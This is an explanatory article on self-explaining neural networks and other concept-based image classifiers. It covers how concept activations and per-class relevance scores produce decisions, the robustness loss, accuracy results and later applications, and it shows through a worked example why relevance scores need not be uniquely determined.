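# How per-class relevance scores explain the decisions of concept-based image classifiers

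## What are concepts and relevance scores in an image classifier?

A concept-based image classifier first computes a short list of numbers from the image, each measuring how strongly one feature is present, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit or a red wing on a bird. For each class, it then multiplies every number by a weight for that class and adds up the results. It picks the class with the highest total. Researchers call the features concepts and the weights relevance scores, and they offer the two together as an explanation of the decision. For example, the explanation might be that the classifier labelled an image as a 7 because the image contains a certain stroke and that stroke has a large positive weight for 7.

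An ordinary neural network may pass an image through millions of weights, with no stage at which a person could say what the numbers stand for. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) introduced the self-explaining neural network (SENN), an early attempt to add such a stage without losing much accuracy. SENN learns both the concepts and the relevance scores from data.

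### From an image to ten class scores

Much of the work on these classifiers uses MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 brightness values. A classifier takes in these values and outputs ten numbers, one for each class (the digits 0 to 9). These numbers are called class scores, or logits, and can take any value, positive or negative.

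A function called softmax turns the class scores into probabilities. It raises the constant $e$ (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probability of class $c$ is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k}}$$

where $s_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all ten classes. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Only the differences between scores matter: a lead of one point makes a 7 about 2.7 times as probable as a 0, wherever the two scores happen to lie. A score of 5 for the 7 therefore means little by itself. If the other nine digits score zero, the 7 is a fairly confident answer. If the 9 scores 8, the classifier answers 9 instead.

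The simplest way to get ten scores out of 784 pixels is a linear model, which multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the products:

$$s_c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{784} w_{jc}\,x_j + b_c$$

Here $x_j$ is the brightness of pixel $j$, $w_{jc}$ is that pixel's weight for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant for the class. Each digit has 784 weights, for 7,840 in all. O'Reilly's *Not another MNIST tutorial with TensorFlow* compares each digit's weights to a transparent cheat sheet that a teacher lays over a multiple-choice exam to grade it. As *MNIST for ML beginners* explains, a weight is positive if ink at that pixel is evidence for the digit and negative if it is evidence against. A pixel in the middle of the image typically gets a negative weight for 0, since people leave the centre of a zero blank.

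### The linear model as a template

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola start their design from the linear model because they consider it interpretable, meaning that a person can follow how the inputs lead to the output. They give three reasons. First, each input is something that somebody observed or measured, so a reader knows what it refers to. Second, the sign and size of each coefficient show whether a feature raises or lowers the output and by how much. Third, the model only adds its terms together, so a reader can understand the effect of one feature without working out how it interacts with the rest.

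Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already disputed the premise that linear models are interpretable. He argued that people mean several things by "interpretable", and that linear models do well on only some of them. One meaning is that a person could step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with very many inputs fails that test, since a calculation with 7,840 multiplications, for example, is too long to check by hand. Another meaning is that every input and every weight makes intuitive sense. A model fails that test if its inputs are heavily engineered, as they often must be for a linear model to compete with a neural network. Even weights that look sensible can depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also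 has inputs for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. He does grant that the training of linear models is well understood, to the point where one can prove that it arrives at a unique solution.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) later gave a formal defence of the common intuition that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. It ranks types of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions, and proves that linear models are strictly more interpretable on this measure, under standard assumptions of complexity theory. This does not really address Lipton's point about inputs, because a fast answer about a feature that nobody understands still doesn't explain much.

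So the linear model is a good template if it has few inputs and those inputs mean something to the reader. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, similarly describe sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero, as comprehensible and easy to visualise. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola include both conditions in their definition of a self-explaining model.

These classifiers drop the fixed weights of a linear classifier to improve accuracy. On MNIST, a plain linear classifier working on raw pixels got 12 percent of test digits wrong, the weakest result on the original results list. SENN's error rate stayed below 1.3 percent with any reasonable choice of settings.

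### Why strokes and not pixels

Pixels meet neither condition. Even a tiny MNIST image has 784 of them, and a grey value at row 12, column 15 means nothing to a reader by itself. If a handwritten 7 were two pixels further to the right, a person would still see a 7, but much of the ink would fall under different weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola add that pixel-level explanations tend to be noisy, are sensitive to artefacts too faint to see, and can be disrupted by a change as simple as a constant shift of the input. They also point out that people rely on strokes and other larger features when looking at an image. A doctor reading a scan for cancer looks early on at how rugged, irregular or elongated the tissue is, and these features are also strong predictors of a tumour.

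When the units are strokes or parts, an explanation needs only a few lines, each about something the reader might recognise, instead of a heat map of 784 values. But a heat map shows where in the image the evidence lies, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that pixel-based methods give more granular information. With strokes or parts, the reader also has to find out what each unit stands for, which isn't necessary with pixels.

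Researchers do not agree on what a concept is. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) say in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* that the term most commonly means something a person could describe in words, such as "ear" or "fluffy". Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs*, define it more loosely as a frequent or relevant pattern in the training images, which may or may not carry much meaning. Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, thought a precise definition hard to give and listed desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, and different people should attach similar meanings to them. The examples should resemble one another more than they resemble examples of other concepts. The classifier should also need the concept to recognise the class correctly.

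In the broadest sense, which covers every design in the field, a concept is a feature larger than a pixel that the classifier uses as a unit. In some designs, people choose the concepts. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes one such design, the concept bottleneck model, in which one layer of the network has a separate neuron for each named concept, such as wing colour. The training images need labels for the concepts as well as for the classes. A self-explaining neural network (SENN) for images learns the concepts itself, and they have no names.

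Prototypes show what an unnamed concept stands for. A prototype is an example image, or a learned point that can be displayed as an image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the few training images in which the concept is strongest. For one of their MNIST concepts, these were mostly 7s, and they interpreted the concept as a diagonal stroke. This is their interpretation, since the network gives the concept a number but no verbal label.

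### A relevance score for every concept and class

The concept activation $h_i(x)$ is the number that measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in image $x$. There is one activation per concept, whichever class is under consideration. The relevance score $\theta_{ic}(x)$ is the weight that concept $i$ receives for class $c$ on that image. Multiplying the two gives the contribution, the amount that concept $i$ adds to the score of class $c$ (or takes away from it, if the product is negative). With $k$ concepts, the class score is the sum of the contributions:

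$$s_c(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_{ic}(x)\,h_i(x)$$

This is the linear model again, with concepts in place of pixels and relevance scores in place of weights. The only other difference is the $(x)$ after $\theta$, which means that the weights may change from image to image. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls such weights local, and weights that are the same for all images global. It credits SENN with pioneering the use of local weights in neural networks. Marcinkevičs and Vogt note that statisticians had studied linear models with varying coefficients well before SENN.

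Each class needs its own set of relevance scores. If all ten digits shared a single score for each concept, their sums would be identical, and softmax would give every digit a probability of one tenth, whatever the image. A long diagonal stroke should raise the score of the 7 and lower the score of the 0, which has no straight lines. The blog post *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by a student who rebuilt SENN with three classmates, gives a similar example from a modified version of the network. One concept, which seemed to capture how the diagonal of a 7 joins its top bar, contributed positively to the 7 and negatively to the 5.

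A SENN for MNIST therefore puts out ten times as many relevance scores as it has concepts. With five concepts there are five activations and fifty relevance scores. The softmax formula also shows how two digits compare:

$$\ln\frac{p_7}{p_0} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big(\theta_{i7}(x) - \theta_{i0}(x)\big)\,h_i(x)$$

A classifier's preference for a 7 over a 0 depends on the difference between the relevance scores for the two classes. A concept with a large positive relevance for the 7 doesn't favour the 7 over the 0 if its relevance for the 0 is just as large. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that in classification they are mainly interested in the scores for the predicted class, which are only one of the two sets needed for this comparison.

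Papers use the word "relevance" differently. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) calls a concept's relevance positive or negative according to whether the concept contributes for or against the target class, so "relevance" there means something close to the contribution. The difference between a relevance score and a contribution matters whenever activations can be negative. As the student review points out, a positive relevance score multiplied by a negative activation counts against the class, so a reader who saw only the score would get the direction wrong.

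### Built-in and post-hoc explanation

A SENN calculates its class scores from the same concepts and relevance scores that it displays. Researchers also call models with such built-in explanations "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" or "explainable by design". A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that identifies what may have mattered to a classifier trained without built-in explanations. A familiar example is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels whose change would most affect the score.

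Lipton acknowledges that post-hoc methods have the practical advantage of working on existing models without reducing their accuracy. But he warns that a saliency map may look very different after a change to a single pixel, and that tuning a method to satisfy users can lead to plausible but misleading explanations. Ji and colleagues add that such methods often fail to capture how the trained model processes its input. In theory, a built-in explanation is less prone to this problem because the numbers it displays are the ones that produced the class score.

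The two categories overlap. A convolutional neural network, the standard network for images, usually ends by averaging its features over all positions in the image and passing the averages through a linear layer with one score per class. Boubekki and Clemmensen prove that a network of this form already satisfies a formal definition of a self-explainable model, with each class's weight vector as its one prototype, but they found that these vectors are poor prototypes. On MNIST, the average cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and the network's internal representations of that class's images was 0.48, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. When they replaced the weight vectors with five cluster centres per class, the similarity rose to 0.83 and test accuracy stayed at 99.4 percent. A linear last layer, which nearly every image classifier has, therefore explains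 very little by itself, because the reader still does not know what the weighted features represent.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set three requirements for any explanation, built-in or post-hoc. Explicitness means that a person can understand the explanation immediately. Faithfulness means that the scores match what the classifier actually uses. Stability means that similar images receive similar explanations. They assess explicitness by looking at examples and measure the other two. The linear form alone guarantees none of the three. If a deep network can set the relevance scores without constraint, they write, the model is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network. SENN's training therefore penalizes relevance scores that change too abruptly between similar images.

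## How does a self-explaining network estimate relevance for each class?

A self-explaining neural network (SENN) estimates relevance with a dedicated neural network called the parametrizer, which takes the whole image as input and outputs a score for each combination of concept and class. A second network, the concept encoder, computes the concept activations from the same image. The aggregator then multiplies each score by its concept's activation and adds up the products for each class.

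The training data don't include correct relevance scores for the parametrizer to learn from. MNIST labels each image only with its digit, so the parametrizer learns whatever scores help the network predict that digit. Many different sets of scores would do that equally well, and most would be useless as explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add terms to the training objective that favour scores which behave like the weights of a linear model.

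### Five activations and fifty scores

In the version for MNIST, the concept encoder starts with two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. A final layer turns the result into one activation per concept. The parametrizer has two convolutional layers of the same size as the encoder's, but its final layer has ten outputs per concept, one for each class (CREATIS-MYRIAD, 2023).

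With five concepts, the fifty relevance scores form a table with a row for each digit and a column for each concept. To compute the class score for the digit 7, the aggregator multiplies each entry in that digit's row by the activation of its concept and adds up the five products. It does the same for the other nine digits, using the same five activations. The score of class $c$ is $f_c(x) = \sum_i \theta_{ic}(x)\,h_i(x)$.

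SENN computes a new relevance table for each image. It computes all ten rows, one per digit, because softmax needs the scores for all ten classes, although the paper mainly shows the row for the predicted digit.

Most of the model's capacity is in the parametrizer. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted SENN to stay accurate even when the concepts are very simple, such as the raw inputs. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the encoder has the same layers as for MNIST, while the parametrizer has five convolutional layers with up to 512 filters each and two more hidden layers before its outputs.

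A reader could check the final sum by hand, but not how either network computed the numbers that go into it. *FLAN*, a paper on additive models for biological data, points out that SENN is additive only in its last layer. Both networks take in the whole image, so the class score can be divided among concepts but not among pixels.

### Five conditions for a self-explaining model

A plain sum is not the only possible aggregator. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define a self-explaining model more generally, as any function $g$ of the $k$ contributions:

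$$f(x) = g\big(\theta_1(x)h_1(x), \dots, \theta_k(x)h_k(x)\big)$$

The definition has five conditions:

- P1: $g$ is monotone and splits completely into separate terms, one per contribution, so that the effect of one concept does not depend on the size of another.
- P2: Raising a contribution never lowers the output.
- P3: Between similar images, the relevance scores change by no more than some multiple of the change in the activations.
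- P4: Each concept is something a person can interpret.
- P5: The number of concepts is small.

Whether a model satisfies P1 and P2 depends only on the choice of $g$. A sum satisfies both, and so does a weighted sum with positive weights. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave P4 and P5 to the model's builder, since the right concepts and how many to use depend on the task. The definition also covers some much older methods, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an image the label of the training images most like it. A model that meets the definition is a self-explaining neural network when a neural network computes its relevance scores.

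P3 needs a more exact statement. For every image $x_0$ there must be a distance $\delta$ and a constant $L$ such that

$$\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

for every image $x$ closer to $x_0$ than $\delta$. This resembles Lipschitz continuity, a standard limit on how fast a function can change, except that the right-hand side measures the change in concepts and not in pixels. One consequence is that a nearby image with exactly the same activations as $x_0$ must also have the same relevance scores, and therefore the same class scores. Nothing else that differs between the two images can affect the decision. Both $\delta$ and $L$ may vary from one image to the next. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that a single limit for all images might be too strict, because real data often occupy a small and irregularly shaped part of the space of possible inputs.

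### Why the scores cannot vary freely

Without P3, the SENN formula would place no real restriction on the classifier. For example, the first concept could have an activation of 1 for every image, and its relevance for each class could be the class score from any ordinary neural network, however opaque. If all other relevance scores are zero, the sum of the products is exactly that network's output. The model has the form of a SENN, but its explanation for a 7 is that concept 1 had a high relevance for 7, which only repeats the class score under another name.

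Before SENN, statisticians studied varying-coefficient models, which are linear models whose weights are smooth functions of other variables, such as time. Fan and Zhang credit two papers from the early 1990s, by Cleveland, Grosse and Shyu and by Hastie and Tibshirani, with developing these models' potential. In SENN, according to Marcinkevičs and Vogt, the weights are instead functions of the inputs themselves.

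*Contextual Explanation Networks* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2017) describes the closest precursor. In one task, the method classifies households as poor or not poor from satellite images and survey answers. A neural network takes the satellite image as input and produces the weights of a linear model, which then makes the prediction from the survey answers. An answer can therefore have a larger weight in a city than in a village. Readers already understand the survey answers, so the network doesn't need to learn concepts.

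Al-Shedivat and colleagues also described how such a model can fail. If the image alone is enough to predict the class, the network may learn one set of weights for each class. It then identifies the class from the image and produces the weights that give this answer, regardless of the survey data. They demonstrated this with an artificial dataset in which the context alone was enough to predict which of two classes a point belonged to. A model with two sets of weights used each set for the points of only one class, and neither set described a real boundary between the classes.

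Their remedy was a training term that rewards the model when the weights by themselves reveal little about the class. They also proved a lower bound on how much the features then add to accuracy. If the model is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and knowing the weights leaves at least $\delta$ bits of uncertainty about which of $m$ classes is correct, the features add at least

$$\frac{\delta - 1}{\log_2 m} - \varepsilon$$

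With ten equally common classes, the bound can be as high as $0.70 - \varepsilon$. With two classes, the uncertainty is at most one bit, so the bound is at most zero and guarantees nothing.

SENN is more vulnerable to this failure than the poverty model because its parametrizer and concept encoder receive the same image, so the parametrizer always has enough information to identify the digit without the concepts. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a different safeguard: they penalize relevance scores that do not act like local weights.

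### Deriving the robustness loss

In a linear model, a weight shows how much the output changes when its input changes by one unit. This is no longer true if the weight itself depends on the input. For example, a model with one input, one concept and one class could have concept activation $h(x) = x$ and relevance score $\theta(x) = x$, so that its output is $\theta(x)h(x) = x^2$. At $x = 3$, the score is 3 and the output is 9. Increasing the concept activation by 0.1 raises the output to 9.61. This increase is about twice the 0.3 that a fixed weight of 3 would produce, because the relevance score increases as well.

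Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola wanted the relevance scores to predict such changes correctly, at least for small changes around each image. They start from the case in which the relevance scores are constants. The class score then depends on the image only through the activations, which they write as $z = h(x)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x f_c = \nabla_z f_c \cdot J_h(x)$$

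For MNIST, the left-hand side is a list of 784 numbers, each giving the effect of one pixel on the class score. $J_h(x)$ is the Jacobian of the concept encoder, a table of how fast each concept's activation changes with each pixel. With five concepts, it has 5 rows and 784 columns. The factor $\nabla_z f_c$ lists the effect of each concept on the class score. In a linear model, it is the list of weights.

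The aim is therefore that $\theta_c(x)$, the row of relevance scores for class $c$, should be close to $\nabla_z f_c$. This is hard to enforce directly, so they put $\theta_c(x)$ in the place of $\nabla_z f_c$ in the chain rule and penalise the difference between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \big\|\nabla_x f_c(x) - \theta_c(x)^{\mathsf T} J_h(x)\big\|$$

This is the robustness loss. Standard software can compute every term in it by automatic differentiation. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post on a student project, describes the loss more simply as a comparison between the gradient of the whole model and the gradient the model would have if its relevance scores were fixed. In the example with one input, the first gradient is 6 and the second is 3, so the loss is 3. For an ordinary linear model, the loss is zero.

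When the aggregator is a sum, the product rule shows exactly what the loss penalises:

$$\nabla_x f_c(x) - \theta_c(x)^{\mathsf T} J_h(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(x)\,\nabla_x \theta_{ic}(x)$$

The right-hand side is the part of the gradient that comes from changes in the relevance scores. If a concept is constant and its relevance score is the class score of an opaque network, this part is the entire gradient of the class score, and the penalty equals the size of that gradient.

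Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call the loss a proxy, and it is weaker than P3 in two ways. The loss weights each change in a relevance score by the activation of its concept, so the score of a concept with zero activation can change abruptly without increasing the loss. Changes in the scores of different concepts can also cancel out.

The robustness loss makes the scores accurate as local weights, but it does not ensure that the network uses the concepts to tell the classes apart. The failure that Al-Shedivat and colleagues described is therefore still possible. Suppose the parametrizer recognises the digit by itself and uses one fixed table of scores for every image it classifies as a 7, another for every 0, and so on. The scores never change within a group, so the robustness loss there is zero. It would be large only at the borders between groups, where there may be few training images. If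 the table for the 7s leads the network to predict a 7 whatever the activations are, the explanation is stable within that group, but the concepts have no influence on the prediction.

### Training the concepts

Relevance scores are of little use if nobody can tell what the concepts are. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would prefer experts to supply them, for example in the form of hand-designed image filters. Another option is to measure how far the image is from each of several stored examples, as in an earlier prototype network by Li and colleagues, which they regard SENN as generalising. Where no such knowledge is available, SENN learns the concepts during training. They set three requirements for learned concepts:

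| Requirement | Meaning | Method in SENN |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The activations keep the relevant information in the image | An autoencoder |
| Diversity | A few concepts that do not overlap are enough to describe an image | A sparsity penalty |
| Grounding | A person can understand each concept immediately | Prototypes |

An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses the input into a few numbers and one that tries to rebuild the input from them. In SENN, the concept encoder is the compressing network, and a decoder, used only during training, is the rebuilding network. With five concepts, the decoder has to rebuild a 784-pixel digit from five activations. The penalty increases as the copy gets worse. This prevents the encoder from recording only the digit's identity, which would be enough for classification but would leave nothing to explain. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks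 Revisited* objects that the penalty also rewards the encoder for recording things that have no bearing on the class.

The sparsity penalty pushes most activations towards zero, so each image activates only a few concepts. The student review *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* accepts this effect but notes that the penalty does not stop two concepts from overlapping.

The training objective has no term for grounding, which depends on someone interpreting the prototypes after training. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention two alternatives to using training images as prototypes, but tried neither. One is to generate an artificial image that activates one concept strongly and the others weakly, and the other is to inspect the encoder's learned filters.

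The full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_\theta(f) + \xi\,\mathcal{L}_h(x, \hat{x})$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, with $y$ as the correct class. The second is the robustness loss, and the third is the concept loss, where $\hat{x}$ is the decoder's reconstruction of the image. In the paper's formula, the third term is a reconstruction penalty, but the appendix defines $\xi$ as the strength of the sparsity penalty and sets it to 0.00002. In the student review, the concept loss is the sum of the reconstruction and sparsity penalties.

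Training minimizes all three loss terms together, so the encoder learns concepts that are useful for both classifying and reconstructing the image. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy can be traded for more stable scores. At $\lambda = 0$, training does not penalize the parametrizer for unstable scores.

### Accuracy in 2018

On MNIST the constraints reduced accuracy very little. Without the robustness loss, SENN classified 99.11 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly (89 errors), slightly better than is typical for LeNet, the small convolutional network on which its layers are based. At $\lambda = 1$, the strongest setting that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used, it got 98.7 percent (about 130 errors). The model that produced the explanations shown in the paper got 99.03 percent (97 errors).

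On CIFAR-10, SENN reached 78.56 percent accuracy, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola considered on par with other regularised models of that size. They also tested it on COMPAS, a table of personal data with scores for the risk of reoffending, using its columns directly as concepts. SENN reached 82.02 percent, compared with 78.54 percent for logistic regression, a linear model with fixed weights.

The student review reports similar accuracies on MNIST and COMPAS, but in its version accuracy fell considerably more as $\lambda$ increased. It also cautions that both datasets are easy, so good results on them do not show that SENN can match the best conventional networks. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show this either, because SENN was compared only with models of similar size. The 2018 figures do show that a classifier can pass all its information through a short weighted sum and still classify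 handwritten digits about as well as an ordinary small network. This is less surprising given how much freedom the parametrizer has.

### Where the design is still in use

SENN still appears in reviews as a standard type of model. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) rates its interpretability 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for ordinary neural networks and 5 for linear regression. The score is not higher because understanding the learned concepts may take domain knowledge or further techniques. Some successors change the relevance scores. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, 2024), for example, reduces the relation between a feature and a class to positive, negative or neutral.

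Recent applications often don't involve images. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, used SENN at Ericsson Research to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. The possible actions replace the classes, and the model learns from a reward for connection quality instead of from labelled examples. Its 13 inputs, such as signal strength and the load on each station, already have clear meanings, so the researchers used them as the concepts and left out the encoder.

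In one variant, Nowosadko and colleagues also added a constant for each action, which the original SENN formula leaves out. Without it, the relevance scores have to reflect any general preference for an action as well as the reasons specific to the situation. They expected the constant to make the explanations less noisy, and found that it made little difference to performance.

In a simulation with three phones and three base stations, the SENN without the constant earned an average return of 1.805 over fifteen runs, against 1.803 for an ordinary deep network and 1.428 for the best rule-based method in current use. Its median was lower than the deep network's, at 1.807 against 1.890. Returns varied by about 0.2 between runs, so neither difference between the two networks means much.

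Their explanations also use the rows that the 2018 paper mostly left out. For each concept, they take its contribution to the chosen action and subtract its largest contribution to any other action. The result shows whether the concept contributed more to the chosen action than to any of the alternatives.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Farfoura, Alkhatib and Connie, 2026) applies the design to recordings from pressure sensors under the feet of 306 people, 214 of whom had Parkinson's disease. The model has 16 concepts and only 16 relevance scores, because a single set of weights is enough to decide between two classes. Unlike in the original SENN, the encoder and the relevance network share most of their layers and separate only near the end. Training encourages sparse and stable relevance scores, and also directly penalises overlap between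 concepts.

The model detected 91 percent of the people with Parkinson's, but it also flagged about a third of the healthy people. Farfoura and colleagues report that it did not perform significantly worse than four conventional networks, since the confidence intervals overlapped. However, the test set included so few healthy people that the intervals were wide, and the comparison could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The interval for the share of healthy people correctly identified as healthy ran from 49 to 86 percent.

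## How are concepts and scores combined to explain one decision?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define SENN's explanation of a decision as a list of the network's concepts, each with its activation and relevance score. A concept with a large positive score may not have been a reason for the answer, even though readers would naturally take it as one and the network used every number in the list.

### A worked example

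The following example is invented. A classifier with four concepts has to decide whether an image shows a 9, a 4 or a 7, and computes these numbers:

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Relevance for 9 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Relevance for 4 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Relevance for 7 | −1 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The contributions, class scores and probabilities are then:

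| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Concept 4 | Class score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 3.85 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 1.55 | 0.09 |
| 7 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |

The classifier answers 9, and fairly confidently.

### Signs and scales

Concept 3 adds 0.4 to the score of the 9 because its relevance score for that digit (−1) and its activation (−0.4) are both negative. For the 4, its relevance score is 1.5, so it contributes −0.6. Someone who saw only the relevance scores would wrongly conclude that concept 3 is evidence for a 4 and against a 9. The student review *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* warns against this mistake. It is also unclear what a negative activation means, since a stroke is either present to some degree or absent.

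The size of a relevance score is no more reliable than its sign. Suppose that the concept encoder gave concept 4 an activation of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and that the parametrizer made up for this by multiplying the concept's scores by ten, to 5, 5 and 10. All the contributions would stay the same, and so would the probabilities. But concept 4 would now have the highest relevance score for the 9, ahead of concept 1, while still adding only 0.05 to a total of 3.85. In general, for any number $a$ other than zero,

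$$\theta_{ic}(x)\,h_i(x) = \frac{\theta_{ic}(x)}{a}\cdot a\,h_i(x)$$

If $a$ is −1, the activation and all the scores of the concept change sign, and the classifier still gives the same answers.

SENN's training barely constrains the scale. Both networks end in a fully connected layer whose weights can absorb the factor $a$, and the decoder can undo it. The robustness loss stays the same because it depends on the scale only through products in which $a$ cancels. The sparsity penalty favours small activations, and therefore large relevance scores, but it is very weak in SENN. Even SENN's stability condition, P3, depends on the scale. If all activations were ten times larger and all scores ten times smaller, the constant $L$ in that condition could be a hundred times smaller, without any change in the classifier's answers.

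The sign of a contribution shows whether the concept raised or lowered the class score, and rescaling does not affect the contribution. But each contribution concerns only one class, so it does not by itself show why the classifier chose one class over another.

### Why a 9, and why not a 4?

Philosophers and social scientists have argued that people who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. Wang and Wang (2022) apply this to image classifiers in *Why Not Other Classes?*. Someone who asks why an image is a 9 implicitly wants to know why it is not something else, and that question has a different answer.

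In the example, the 9 leads the 4 by 2.3 points, which makes it about ten times as probable. Subtracting the contributions to the 4 from those to the 9 divides this lead among the concepts:

$$1.6 - 0.3 + 1.0 + 0 = 2.3$$

Concept 2 makes the second-largest contribution to the 9, but it adds more to the 4, so it reduces the 9's lead by 0.3. It could be a long stroke down the right-hand side, which both digits have. Concept 3 adds little to the 9 but accounts for 1.0 of the lead, mostly by lowering the 4's score. Concept 4 has no effect on this choice.

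Deleting concept 2 from the classifier shows the difference between the two questions. The class scores become 2.85, 0.25 and −0.5, and the probability of a 9 rises from 0.88 to 0.90. Concept 2 therefore adds one point to the score of the 9 but makes the answer 9 slightly less likely.

The explanation also depends on which digit the 9 is compared with. The 9 scores 3.35 points higher than the 7, and concept 1 accounts for 3.2 of those points and concept 2 for none. With ten digits, the predicted digit can be compared with nine others, and each comparison requires the other digit's scores as well.

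### Adding a constant to every class

The contributions to a single class have a more basic problem. Take any list of constants $v_1, \dots, v_k$, one per concept, and add $v_i$ to the relevance score of concept $i$ for every class:

$$\theta'_{ic}(x) = \theta_{ic}(x) + v_i$$

Every class score then changes by the same amount, $A(x) = \sum_i v_i h_i(x)$. Softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{s_c + A}}{\sum_k e^{s_k + A}} = \frac{e^{A}\,e^{s_c}}{e^{A}\sum_k e^{s_k}} = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

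The new model therefore gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible image.

One might expect the robustness loss to tell the two models apart, since its purpose is to make the relevance scores behave like local weights. However, if it uses the gradients of the class scores, as in the original formula, it has the same value for both. The gradient of the class score gains the term $v^{\mathsf T}J_h(x)$, and so does the expression that the loss subtracts from it:

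$$\big(\nabla_x s_c + v^{\mathsf T}J_h\big) - \big(\theta_c + v\big)^{\mathsf T}J_h = \nabla_x s_c - \theta_c^{\mathsf T}J_h$$

The other parts of the training objective depend only on the probabilities, the activations and the reconstructed image, so they don't change either, and the objective has the same value for all of these models. This would not be true if the loss used the gradients of the probabilities, because those would stay the same while the subtracted expression changed.

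In the example, adding −3 to the three relevance scores of concept 2 turns them into −1, −0.4 and −1. Its contribution to the score for a 9 goes from 1.0 to −0.5. The class scores fall to 2.35, 0.05 and −1.0, but the probabilities stay at 0.88, 0.09 and 0.03. Concept 2 now counts as evidence against a 9 instead of for it, yet no experiment on the classifier's answers could distinguish the two versions.

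So the classifier's decisions don't determine whether concept 2 supports the 9. They also don't determine whether concept 1 contributes most to the 9, because adding a large enough constant could put any active concept first. The same is true of most remarks of the form "this concept had a strong positive influence on the prediction", which is how Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe their digit examples.

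The change leaves the differences between classes the same. Concept 2 now contributes −0.5 to the 9 and −0.2 to the 4, so it still favours the 4 by 0.3, and concept 1 still does more than concept 3 to separate the 9 from the 4. Deleting a concept from all classes at once also has the same effect in both versions. Without concept 2, for example, both give the 9 a probability of 0.90. A SENN with five concepts and ten digits produces fifty relevance scores per image, but only 45 independent differences between them affect the probabilities.

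A trained network does use one definite set of scores, but the constants in them have little to do with the data. For each concept, the parametrizer's last layer has ten biases, one for each digit, through which it can add a constant to the concept's scores. In plain gradient descent, each training step changes these biases by amounts that add up to zero, so their average stays at its initial value. SENN uses Adam, an optimiser that rescales each change separately, so the average can drift, but nothing in the objective pushes it toward a particular value. Two training runs could therefore produce the same classifier with opposite explanations.

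The Parkinson's model described earlier avoids the problem. Its single set of scores already consists of differences between the two classes, so there is no common constant to add.

### Choosing the constant

In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) had already described this problem in simpler classifiers, where each input has one curve per class showing what it contributes at each of its values. They drew six versions of a toy model with one input and three classes. All six make identical predictions, with the probability of one class rising and those of the other two falling as the input increases. Yet all three curves rise in one version, fall in another, and oscillate in a third.

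Zhang and colleagues fix this by picking one version as the standard. A curve may rise only where the average predicted probability of its class does not fall, and may fall only where that probability does not rise. They prove that at least one version always meets this condition, and their method picks the one with the smoothest curves. In most places the method subtracts the average slope of all the curves, except where doing so would break the condition.

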